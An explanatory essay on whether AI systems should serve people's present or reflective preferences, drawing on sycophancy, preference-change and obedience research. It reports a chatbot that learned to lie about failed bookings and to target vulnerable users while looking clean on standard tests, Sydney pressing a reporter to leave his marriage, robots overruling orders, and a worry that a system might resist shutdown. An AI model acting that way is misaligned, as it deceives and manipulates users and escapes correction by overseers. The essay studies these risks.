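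Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the desire to continue). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found each conversation. They measured wanting by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended and whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future.

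In the first session, people rated the companion-like versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the companion-like versions had fallen and ratings of the colder ones had risen. People who used the companion-like versions were still about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

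A developer that chose between these models after one session would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the warmer, companion-like ones a month later. The choice would still be correct if only enjoyment mattered, because people still enjoyed those models slightly more. If both trends had continued at the same pace, the difference would have disappeared after roughly 11 more sessions, but the experiment ended before then.

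Of the participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. About 45% came to both like and want it more, 18% came to both like and want it less, and 14% came to like it more without wanting it more.

Companion-like behaviour explains only part of that 23%. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a companion-like version instead of a colder one, one more person will show the pattern. If people also discuss emotional topics, the estimate is one more for every 11. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can miss a chatbot without regretting having used it.

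Talking with the warmer versions for a month did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health, and people found the colder versions just as helpful. Someone who mainly wants help could find a less companion-like chatbot acceptable from the start and come to like it more with use, but someone who wants company may find it disappointing, at least in the first weeks. People preferred a moderately warm version to both the coldest and the warmest ones.

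Flattery may also affect how people see their friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports that users of a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people. In the same study, people who could choose between chatbots picked the sycophantic one over neutral and challenging alternatives. The loss of satisfaction was small, but people choosing a chatbot for its pleasant replies would have little reason to connect that loss to the chatbot.

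### Whether one answer can be welcome now and endorsed later

These studies measure later or more considered judgements, such as a rating after 20 conversations or an expression of regret, rather than fully extrapolated preferences. In the quarrel experiments, even the view that people should be willing to make amends comes from the researchers and the forum's voters, not from the participants.

For Ruth's quarrel with her brother, we can at least say what kind of answer might work. Suppose she would score three possible answers as follows, out of 10, with 6 being good enough:

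| Answer | As she reads it | On reflection |
|---|---|---|
| She did nothing wrong | 9 | 3 |
| She was unkind and should apologize | 3 | 7 |
| His lectures are tiresome, but being left out probably hurt him, and she could ring him | 7 | 8 |

The third answer acknowledges her reasons and also points out what she was overlooking. Cheng and colleagues didn't test an answer like this. But they found that flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so including it might restore some of the user's willingness to make amends.

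The content of an AI's answer has to satisfy both what people want now and what they would want on reflection, because a friendly tone would not be enough. In the first imagined quarrel, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a warm, informal version of the reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no reliable effect on how good participants thought the reply was, or on whether they thought they were in the right.

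Making a chatbot less flattering without that kind of care seems to lower users' approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with a chatbot that had one of several personas. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the "objective" persona and 4.41 for the chatbot's default behaviour, which was already quite sycophantic in the paper's other tests. Trust was also lower for the objective persona, at 3.73 compared with 4.26.

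This result suggests that developers can't remove flattery and keep the same ratings. The objective persona's average rating was still well above the middle of the scale, so the result doesn't show that people found it unacceptable. The ratings also measure how people perceived the chatbot they had talked to, not what they thought of its answers after experiencing their effects.

Later judgements matter because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that this study found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* cites, though, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. A candid answer with good reasons might therefore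 persuade Ruth even if she doesn't enjoy reading it.

A more capable chatbot could write better versions of the third answer because it could judge more accurately what Ruth was ready to hear and how her brother would react to a call. But if its developer trained it only on immediate ratings, it could use the same skill to write more convincing versions of the first answer.

Some conflicts would remain even with a better objective. If Ruth only wants to hear that she was right, no honest answer will please her unless she was. If she wants an honest opinion and hopes it will be favourable, an honest answer gives her part of what she wants now. The participants who praised a flattering chatbot for its honesty seem to have wanted an honest opinion.

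## Systems that can change what people want

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace everything he cares about. He is married to Sam, is committed to his family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. If he took the pill, he would lose interest in all of them and want things that are easier to get. In the version told in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, he would leave Sam and his career, live modestly and spend his days happily reading about science. He would also be more satisfied over his whole life than if he had refused it.

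A controller that could hand out such pills could choose any option and then make people want it, both now and on reflection, instead of looking for one that suits both their present and considered wants. The month of stale cake would have ended Ruth's conflict in this way. The claim that a capable system can satisfy both kinds of wants is therefore too easy to make true unless something limits how the system may change them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, sees the same problem in markets, where an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

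The pill is arguably a benefit. Arneson would be better off afterwards by every general measure of how his life seems to him, including how far it fulfils his desires. He wouldn't be deceived, as he would be in Nozick's machine, and he wouldn't want to go back. People often misjudge what is good for them because they ignore how they will feel later, and Arneson may be making this mistake if he refuses the pill.

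The essay argues that Arneson's refusal to take the pill is different from a refusal to save for retirement. Someone who won't save neglects an older self who will want the money whatever she decides today. The contented science reader will exist only if Arneson takes the pill, so refusing it neglects nobody. Suppose his present life scores 80 out of 100 by his present attitudes, and life after the pill would score 95 by his new attitudes but 20 by his present ones. The pill looks like an improvement only if each life is scored by the attitudes that come with it.

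Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug makes this way of scoring look worse. The drug gives no pleasure, but every morning the addict wakes with an intense desire for another dose, which is always available. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, injecting someone with the drug makes her life better, although she didn't want the addiction and will always regret it.

Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The essay objects that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop someone from slipping him the pill. It favours *preference-affecting* views, on which satisfying people's existing preferences is good, but creating new preferences and satisfying them is neutral. One drawback, for people who care about the long-run future, is that such views give no weight to creating happy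 people for their own sake. A compromise would allow the pill if the gain was large enough, but according to the essay, this still imposes too much on the person.

A reader asked why people may change their own tastes by practice if others may not change those tastes. The author answered that people who practise usually already want their tastes to change. If Ruth takes up the cello in order to love it, her new love of it satisfies a wish she already had.

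### A model in which actions change the scores

In the standard model of a decision-making AI system, the system takes action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to state *s*′, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers whatever affects how she scores results, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, and *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that these are *s*′ and θ′.

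One event can then have several scores, depending on which version of the person judges it. In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his original views. With his original views, he scores a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores these steps at −100 and 100, respectively.

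Suppose the system runs for ten days, with one step per day. The table gives the total according to each version of Bob, the average of those two totals, and the total when each day is scored by Bob's views at the start of that day.

| What the system does | By Bob's original views | By his views as a conspiracy theorist | Average of the two | By the views he holds each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
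| Never shows conspiracy theories | 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 100 |
| Always shows them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |

Bob now prefers never to be shown the theories, but he would later prefer always to be shown them. Both ways of combining these preferences favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist. In the day-by-day count, he hates the first day and enjoys the other nine, so by the third day his enjoyment makes up for the first.

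Mixing the two actions doesn't help. The system would have to show conspiracy theories on at least five of the ten days to bring the conspiracy theorist's total up to zero, but showing them on even one day brings the original Bob's total below zero. If zero is the threshold for "good enough", this is a conflict of acceptability.

More options could resolve the conflict. Suppose the system finds a detective serial that doesn't change Bob's views, and that the original Bob scores at 12 a day and the conspiracy theorist at 60. Over ten days it scores 120 and 600, so it is acceptable to both. But a system that maximized the day-by-day total would still show conspiracy theories, because they total 800 and the serial totals 120. An option acceptable to both helps only if the system's objective doesn't favor changing the person.

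Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of this nudge. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule that uses only the states, actions and scores must treat them alike.

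### Eight objectives and what they do

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different way of deciding whose scores count. Their other main example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but won't start unless his AI assistant encourages him. If he becomes one, he will hate it. The table shows what each objective recommends for Derek and for Bob, who starts with his original views.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
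|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as he is then | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Show them | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as he is at the start | Don't show them | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the system | Don't show them | Encourage him |
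| Constrained real-time | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter how he changes | Don't show them | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person as he is now, for the next step only | Don't show them | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become has to find the result at least as good as inaction | Don't show them | Leave him alone |

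The paper finds that every objective either leads to unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The initial-reward objective protects Bob if he starts with his original views, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. The same objective creates a lasting conflict for Derek, because the system serves his original ambition even though he has since become a poet and is miserable.

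Only the constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". ParetoUD picks a policy that passes the UD test, such that no other passing policy is better for some versions of the person without being worse for others.) But since Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, these cautious objectives also leave her on the sofa. Whenever the versions of a person disagree, a system can't reliably avoid imposing changes the person may reject while also helping them change in ways they may come to value. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a cautious rule leaves a system nothing useful to do, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

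They place Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition under the privileged objective, because it makes an idealized version of people the judge. Current training methods are closer to other objectives. Training a recommender to maximize clicks over time resembles real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles final reward, the objective that gives the system the most freedom to influence people.

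Planning further ahead makes some of these problems worse and others better. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible cognitive states who can move from the first to the second but can't return. They prove that if the change would raise her average real-time reward in the long run, a system that maximizes this reward over a long enough period will always cause it. In contrast, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets more clicks today, but one that looks further ahead may not, because clickbait erodes the user's trust. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

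The examples are deliberately small and show only that each objective can fail, not how often. The model also assumes that the system has access to every version's scores and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. A feed has to show something, so its designers must choose what counts as doing nothing.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit people's ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model, and these users then rated it. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts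 in 28 groups, covering four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the user wanted at the time | What the chatbot learned to do | What the user might want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs | Encouragement to give in | Encourage it | Help to resist |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | A ticket | Say the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip | To know that it failed |
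| Whether to try something harmful for the first time | Help to decide | Leave out the drawbacks | To hear the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | A fair answer |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Some of it only exploited users' existing wants or mistakes. The chatbot that lied about a booking did not change the user's wish for a ticket. The chatbot that asked whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather was trying to change that wish, and so was the one that kept quiet about drawbacks. In that setting, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, though they think some real users might respond similarly.

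In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from clues in their backgrounds and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its responses earned good ratings from each kind of user, much as a controller's should, but the ones it gave vulnerable users were harmful.

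Such behaviour is hard to spot. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored about the same as before its training.

Two precautions worked only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, though, this stopped the chatbot from lying but taught it to change what users wanted instead, by talking them out of booking.

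The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Even so, if a controller that claims to act on people's considered wants is trained on their immediate reactions, it could learn to describe whatever they reward as what they would want on reflection.

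These are early results with small models and simulated people. The researchers saw similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harm, so the experiments don't confirm that longer planning leads to more manipulation.

Evidence from real users has made part of the result more plausible. The flattering GPT-4o update and the high ratings Claude's users gave to disempowering conversations both suggest that people sometimes reward answers that may harm them. Neither case showed a chatbot that had learned to single out vulnerable people. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly rewarded potentially harmful answers, so a better source of feedback may remove much of the incentive to give them.

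### The route to a new situation

A controller can also influence people without persuading them, by choosing the situations they end up in. Suppose Ruth is well off and says that if she were poor, she would save every spare dollar. If she actually became poor, she would spend the money on things that made the week bearable. A controller planning for this possibility could follow her current preference, but the poorer Ruth may resent rules she made before she knew what being poor was like. It could instead follow the preference she would have if she were poor, but then it would be acting on a preference she doesn't have and may never have.

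Some of what people say about distant situations is easier to set aside because it rests on a factual mistake. If Ruth said she would ask her personal accountant for advice if she became poor, she would be wrong about what poor people can afford. Correcting this mistake still wouldn't settle what she would want, because that depends on how she became poor. She might care most about insurance after a ruinous medical bill, refuse to take any risk after a bad investment, or want someone else to look after her money if drinking had made her poor.

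Extrapolated preferences already had several possible end points, and here the controller may be able to choose which one Ruth reaches. If it aims to satisfy whatever she wants when she arrives, it has a reason to choose the route that leaves her easiest to please. Suppose her contentment after each route is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A controller that could choose among 100 independent routes would typically find one that left her at about 7.5. It would report better results than a less capable controller, even though nothing it offered was better by her current standards.

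One precaution is to look for plans that turn out acceptably whichever of Ruth's opinions the controller follows. If she is poor, a plan that saves a little money and lets her withdraw it at any time might suit both her present idea of poverty and her later one. This is another search for a jointly acceptable option, and a more capable AI could be better at it.

The controller could also avoid situations where it is unclear what people's preferences imply. Suppose it could replace people with rough digital copies that behave much as they did. If nobody can tell whether anything valuable about human life would survive, the controller has a reason not to make the copies, even if the copies would approve. This precaution still allows many unfamiliar futures where people's preferences clearly apply, such as one with spaceships and ordinary human relationships, but it rules out some of the options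 that only a very capable system could create.

People could also agree to freeze their preferences at some point. A controller could then no longer gain by changing what people want, but people would be unable to learn from experience.

### Who has to approve a change

Most proposed limits on influence require someone's approval, but they differ on whose approval is needed. The table applies three simple rules to the earlier cases and a new one, in which the system reminds Ruth to open her doctor's letter, which she had been meaning to do.

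| Change | Earlier self approves | Later self approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Arneson the pill | No | Yes | No |
| Nudging Diana to exercise | No | Yes | No |
| Encouraging Derek to become a poet | Yes | No | No |
| Reminding Ruth about the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**The earlier self.** Letting the earlier self decide blocks the pill, but it brings back the conflict between what people want now and what they wanted before. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. If the earlier Alice always decides, the assistant can never respond to a real change of mind. The rule also preserves wishes that were bad from the start. A therapy chatbot that followed the wishes its client had on the first day might encourage the unhealthy thinking that led him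 to seek therapy.

A change could be judged by whether the person approves of it afterwards, which would let people benefit from changes they couldn't have appreciated in advance. *Constructive Alignment* includes a version of this rule, under which people should not be too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened from their later standpoint. By itself, the rule permits the pill and the conversion of Bob, because the person approves afterwards in both cases. The result also depends on when the person is asked. Derek might be proud of his poetry after a week and hate it after a year, so a controller could determine the result by choosing the date.

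Requiring both selves to agree blocks the pill and keeps the reminder, but it also blocks the nudge to Diana. Every conflict between the two selves then remains unless the controller finds an option they both accept. If Diana would happily walk to a café with a friend, both selves might approve of that.

ParetoUD is stricter, since it requires the agreement of every version of the person that the system could produce. A more capable system has more options to offer, but it can also produce more versions of the person, each with a veto. Both versions of Bob preferred the detective serial to nothing, so a system that could produce only those two could offer it. If the system gained the power to make him loathe detective stories, that third Bob could veto the serial, even if the system never intended to create him.

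In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a less rigid rule, that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. No single self then has a veto, but the selves can still conflict over how to set the weights. If both versions of Bob count whether or not he ever becomes a conspiracy theorist, his original views need about 65% of the weight for the rule to favour keeping the conspiracy theories away from him.

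If only the versions of him that come to exist count, and each counts equally, leaving him alone wins by 100 to 0. If each of those versions instead counts in proportion to how many days it lasts, converting him wins by 800 to 100. Under the second rule, the controller can change the result by creating a version that approves and making that version last.

People also have views about how their wants should develop. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences, which are about what to prefer, from *preference-change preferences*, which are about how preferences form. Ruth might wish she liked salad and still object to a system that used hidden images to make her like it. The paper cites the view that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. On that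 view, learning is an acceptable way for preferences to change, but induced addiction is not. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes harm.

This rule could allow nudging Diana, if she wants help becoming more active, and still forbid converting Bob. But it brings back Ruth's conflict at dinner, since she may want cake very much tonight and mildly wish she didn't. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, which leaves open how strong it has to be. A controller could also alter people's meta-preferences, so the rule has to protect those too. With that protection, people like Ruth's brother may never question theirs.

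Besides approval in hindsight, *Constructive Alignment* requires that a system not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, not add to their factual errors, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. It also limits how much the system may change people's preferences. At each step, the designers compare the preferences they expect a person to have with those they would expect under a baseline, such as no intervention or help from a human tutor. There is one limit on the difference at any step and another on the sum of the differences over time.

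The limit on influence would stop the pill, which changes everything at once. It could also stop some changes that people would welcome. When Ruth read her doctor's letter, her score for salad rose from 3 to 7 in one evening. If the limit were 2 points an evening, measured against doing nothing, the system could not have shown her the letter. The designers could avoid this by recording the change as a change in her beliefs, which the model tracks separately. But then a system might steer her a long way with carefully selected true facts.

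The budget has a similar flaw, because a lasting change uses some of it at every step. If Ruth comes to like salad one point more and the system checks monthly, a budget of 24 runs out after two years, even if she is glad of the change. A comparison of expected preferences can instead miss large changes. If a system tossed a coin to decide whether to make her love or hate salad, her average preference might not change.

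The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but fails when someone's existing path includes addiction, violence or discrimination. Measured against that baseline, helping a person recover when she would otherwise become increasingly addicted counts as a large influence, and leaving her alone counts as none. The designers would have to choose a different baseline for her, which would require deciding which changes count as improvements.

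## An order to stop the car: when to follow the request and when to go beyond it

A system that doesn't change what people want still has to decide how to respond to their orders. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car "Please stop the car!" to distinguish four kinds of control. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the first rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good.

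Suppose the passenger is Ruth.

| Response | By her current preferences | By her extrapolated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Halts in the lane | Bad, except in an emergency | The same |
| Pulls onto the shoulder | Good enough for almost any reason she might have | The same |
| Drives to the rest stop | Best if she needs a toilet, bad if she is about to be sick | The same |
| Drives to the gym | Bad | Good only if she would want the workout and wouldn't mind how she got there |

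In the first three rows, the two kinds of preferences agree. Stopping in the lane would follow Ruth's words, but she doesn't want a lorry to hit her, now or on reflection. The car's difficulty is that it doesn't know why she spoke. A more capable car could notice that she looks pale, or remember that she drank two large coffees, and it could find a safe gap in the traffic sooner. Even a simple car could ask whether she can wait four minutes for the rest stop. If she doesn't answer, it should stop on the shoulder.

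The gym is different because Ruth wants to go home but, being so close to diabetes, might on reflection want to exercise. A capable car might satisfy both wishes, perhaps by dropping her a mile from home on a fine evening if she likes the idea of walking the rest. But no car can satisfy both if she wants to be on her sofa at six and would, on reflection, want to be on a treadmill then.

Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. People in control may give contradictory or malicious orders, and a system that decides for them leaves them with no control, so he thinks neither arrangement provides both control and safety. He is writing about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, where he thinks partial safety is worthless. His own example is more encouraging for an ordinary car, because stopping on the shoulder or at the rest stop gives Ruth a good deal of both control and safety.

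### Parts of a person and the rule that combines them

What Ruth wants can be ambiguous even before anyone asks what she would want on reflection. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) uses a toy model of a person whose parts have different goals but share a picture of the world, and a rule turns what the parts want into actions. A system could serve the output of that rule or serve the parts directly, for example by replacing the rule with a better one.

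These can lead to different dinners. Suppose Ruth has three parts, which care about comfort, habit and health, and that the majority decides.

| Part | Cake | Salad | New food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Habit | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Health | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 21 |

Cake beats each alternative by two votes to one, so a system that serves the output of the vote orders cake. A system that serves the parts would order the new food, which has the highest total and scores at least 6 with every part. The new food loses the vote because majority voting ignores how strongly the health part objects to cake. Ruth's current preferences are close to the output of her present rule. Her extrapolated preferences, on one account, are what her parts would settle on after long deliberation.

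Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of how each approach can go wrong. In one, a man asks an AI assistant to help him be more productive at work. He also cares about his friends, his family, sport and art, and he would probably work more, at least for a while, if he stopped caring about them. So the assistant makes him stop caring. It may understand that he doesn't "really want" this, but it acts on his request.

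The assistant could satisfy both his request and his considered wishes by taking over his paperwork and canceling pointless meetings, so that he would get more done without losing his friends. A more capable assistant would have more options like this, but also better ways to weaken his other interests. Kulveit and Hadshar expect a smart learner to work out a person's parts and the rule that combines them, and then perhaps to win more approval by changing the balance between the parts. For example, if a system silenced the part of Ruth that cares about her health, all her remaining parts would choose cake.

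The other example is a holiday planner that serves the parts. A woman asks it for a nice place to go with her partner. It simulates years of her internal dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and that she secretly wants to break up. It then books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

She wants a pleasant holiday now, and if the planner is right, on reflection she would want to leave her partner. She can still leave him after a pleasant holiday, so that option may satisfy both preferences well enough. The horrible hotel goes against her current preferences and probably her extrapolated ones too, since few people would want a machine to end their relationship by ruining their holiday. A more capable planner would predict her preferences more accurately, but she still couldn't check its conclusion.

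Giving every part more time to think might not be fair to all of them. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about several parties who share one machine but have different beliefs. If no change to the machine's policy could help one party without hurting another, the policy must, over time, favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel". A part of Ruth that wants to be a good sister could lose influence because it was bad at forecasting. If thinking time is limited, a part with a simple goal like "eat less sugar" also has an advantage, because its goal is much easier to work out than "be a good sister", which leaves it more time to predict the world.

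One reader suggested avoiding the problem by having AI systems do what people say and cause no damage. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that almost any action carries some risk of damage, so a strict version of the rule might prevent an AI from doing anything, including driving a car.

Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss a real conversation in which Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. He presumably wanted to stay married, but they suggest he also wanted a shocking, memorable story. He got one without leaving his wife, though they don't claim that Sydney planned this. They argue that if designers have no explicit account of how a system should handle conflicting wants, almost anything it does can count as serving one of them.

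### A robot that treats orders as evidence

The parts model doesn't say when a system should disobey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this with a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and a robot that has to learn what she wants from her orders. The value of an action is *θ*·*φ*, where *φ* lists the action's features and *θ* says how much she cares about each one. She makes random mistakes of the Boltzmann kind, so she gives better orders more often. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is the value it expects from its own choice minus the value of doing what she ordered:

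Δ = E[*R*(robot's choice) − *R*(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person's own decisions.

Suppose Ruth's car can take either the motorway or the coast road to work. She always prefers the same one, but the car doesn't know which, and on 20% of mornings she orders the other by mistake. An obedient car takes the road she prefers 80% of the time. A car that acts on inferred preferences takes the road she has ordered more often so far, counting today's order. The table also shows what happens if she makes a mistake on 40% of mornings.

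| Orders so far | Right road, 20% mistakes | Gain over obeying | Right road, 40% mistakes | Gain over obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 points | 60% | 0 points |
| 3 | 90% | 10 points | 65% | 5 points |
| 9 | 98% | 18 points | 73% | 13 points |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 20 points | 85% | 25 points |

The car obeys Ruth's first order because it has no other information about what she wants. Later it overrules some of her orders and is usually right to do so. If she makes more mistakes, the car can eventually gain more by overruling her, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. They also proved that, if its model is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best possible robot obeys every order only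 if the person never makes a mistake.

The robot that performs best on average may be less obedient at first than others. Suppose the car is initially 90% sure that Ruth prefers the motorway, because most passengers do, and her first order is for the coast road. If it believes her orders are right 80% of the time, the odds still favour the motorway by 9 to 4, so it ignores her. If it believes they are right 95% of the time, the odds favour the coast road by 19 to 9, so it obeys. Its behaviour therefore depends on a guess about how careless she is, which the car that simply counts orders doesn't need.

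Milli and colleagues show that this holds more generally. Suppose a robot infers the preferences that would make the person's orders most likely, with no prior assumption about what people usually want. It will follow a first order whenever any other robot of this type would. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how often she makes mistakes. They see this as a reason to prefer it to the theoretically best robot.

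### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Obedience can beat inference when the robot doesn't account for something the person cares about. Suppose Ruth prefers the motorway when she is alone and the coast road when her brother is with her, which is on 30% of trips. In either case she gives the right order 80% of the time, but the car doesn't record who is in it. She says "motorway" on 62% of trips, so the car infers that she prefers the motorway and sometimes misspeaks, and it always takes the motorway. It is right on 70% of trips, whereas an obedient car would be right on 80%. Inference would do better if her brother came on fewer than 20% of trips.

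Recording something irrelevant does much less harm. If the car also tracked the weather, it would have to learn her preference separately for wet and dry days, which would take about twice as many trips. It would follow more of her orders while it learned, but would eventually get the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

A robot may keep ignoring an order if it doesn't consider the feature that matters to the person giving it. Suppose there are three routes, which take one, two and three hours and cost £10, £20 and £30. Ruth asks for the middle one because it passes the sea. If the car considers only time and money, it will never take that route, even if she asks every day, because no set of preferences about time and money makes it the best. If she wants to save time or money, the first route is better, and if she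 wants to spend more of both, the third is.

The robot can also use such orders to detect that its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the first ten orders and check whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to the action ordered. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this precaution improved results when the model was missing features and barely worsened them when it wasn't.

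The precaution wouldn't help with Ruth's problem at dinner, because a model in which she loves cake fits a month of cake orders well. If she read her doctor's letter and ordered salad on the thirtieth evening, a system that assumed her tastes were fixed would treat the salad as a random mistake and bring her cake. This kind of system infers her current preferences with the random mistakes removed. To get closer to her extrapolated preferences, it would need a model of her systematic mistakes and a record of what she has learned.

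Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes are not really random, and cite other work that models people with false beliefs or wishes that are inconsistent over time. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now.

### Helping with the next step

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a middle position. His *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two things a system could learn about a person. An *ambitious* learner works out what she wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after her death, and may spend months or years on steps towards it that she would never have chosen. A *narrow* learner works out what she is trying to do now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It can correct what she would recognize as mistakes,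 but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones.

A narrow learner would take Ruth to the rest stop but not to the gym. At dinner, it could mention the unopened letter before ordering the cake, because she would probably agree that a blood test result is worth knowing. If she read the letter and changed her mind, the conflict would end, but if she still wanted cake, the learner would order it.

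Christiano prefers to start with the narrow approach because ambitious learning seems hard. It requires answers to questions on which people are uncertain or contradict themselves, such as how much weight to give to other people's welfare, and he doesn't see how to get them even with unlimited computing power. In *Act based agents*, he adds that a system focused on short-term wishes can tolerate a good deal of misunderstanding. It needs only a vague idea of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. If it understands their wishes roughly right, it will ask them what to do and not manipulate them, and they can correct its remaining mistakes.

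Helping people with their short-term goals can also do much for their long-term ones. People generally want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand their own wishes better, and a system could help with all three without knowing what they will finally value. It could also catch errors in someone's reasoning while she deliberates. She would then work out her considered wishes herself, with help, and the system wouldn't have to predict them.

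Christiano has also described his aim as satisfying *short-term preferences on reflection*, which are what someone would want to happen soon if she had a long time to think about it. This goes further than narrow learning. The preferences are about events in the near future, but she can consider distant consequences when forming them. Ruth's short-term preference on reflection for tonight is therefore salad, because of what cake would do to her over the next ten years.

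A system that acted on this could make the actual Ruth unhappy. Christiano replies that, on reflection, people usually want to stay informed and in control. If a system that understood people well decided not to defer to them, he would expect it to be right on average. Wei Dai worries that the system could be wrong about how someone would reflect. It might then resist her attempt to switch it off because it believed she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that designers may want to guarantee that people can correct a system even if those people would, on reflection, prefer otherwise.

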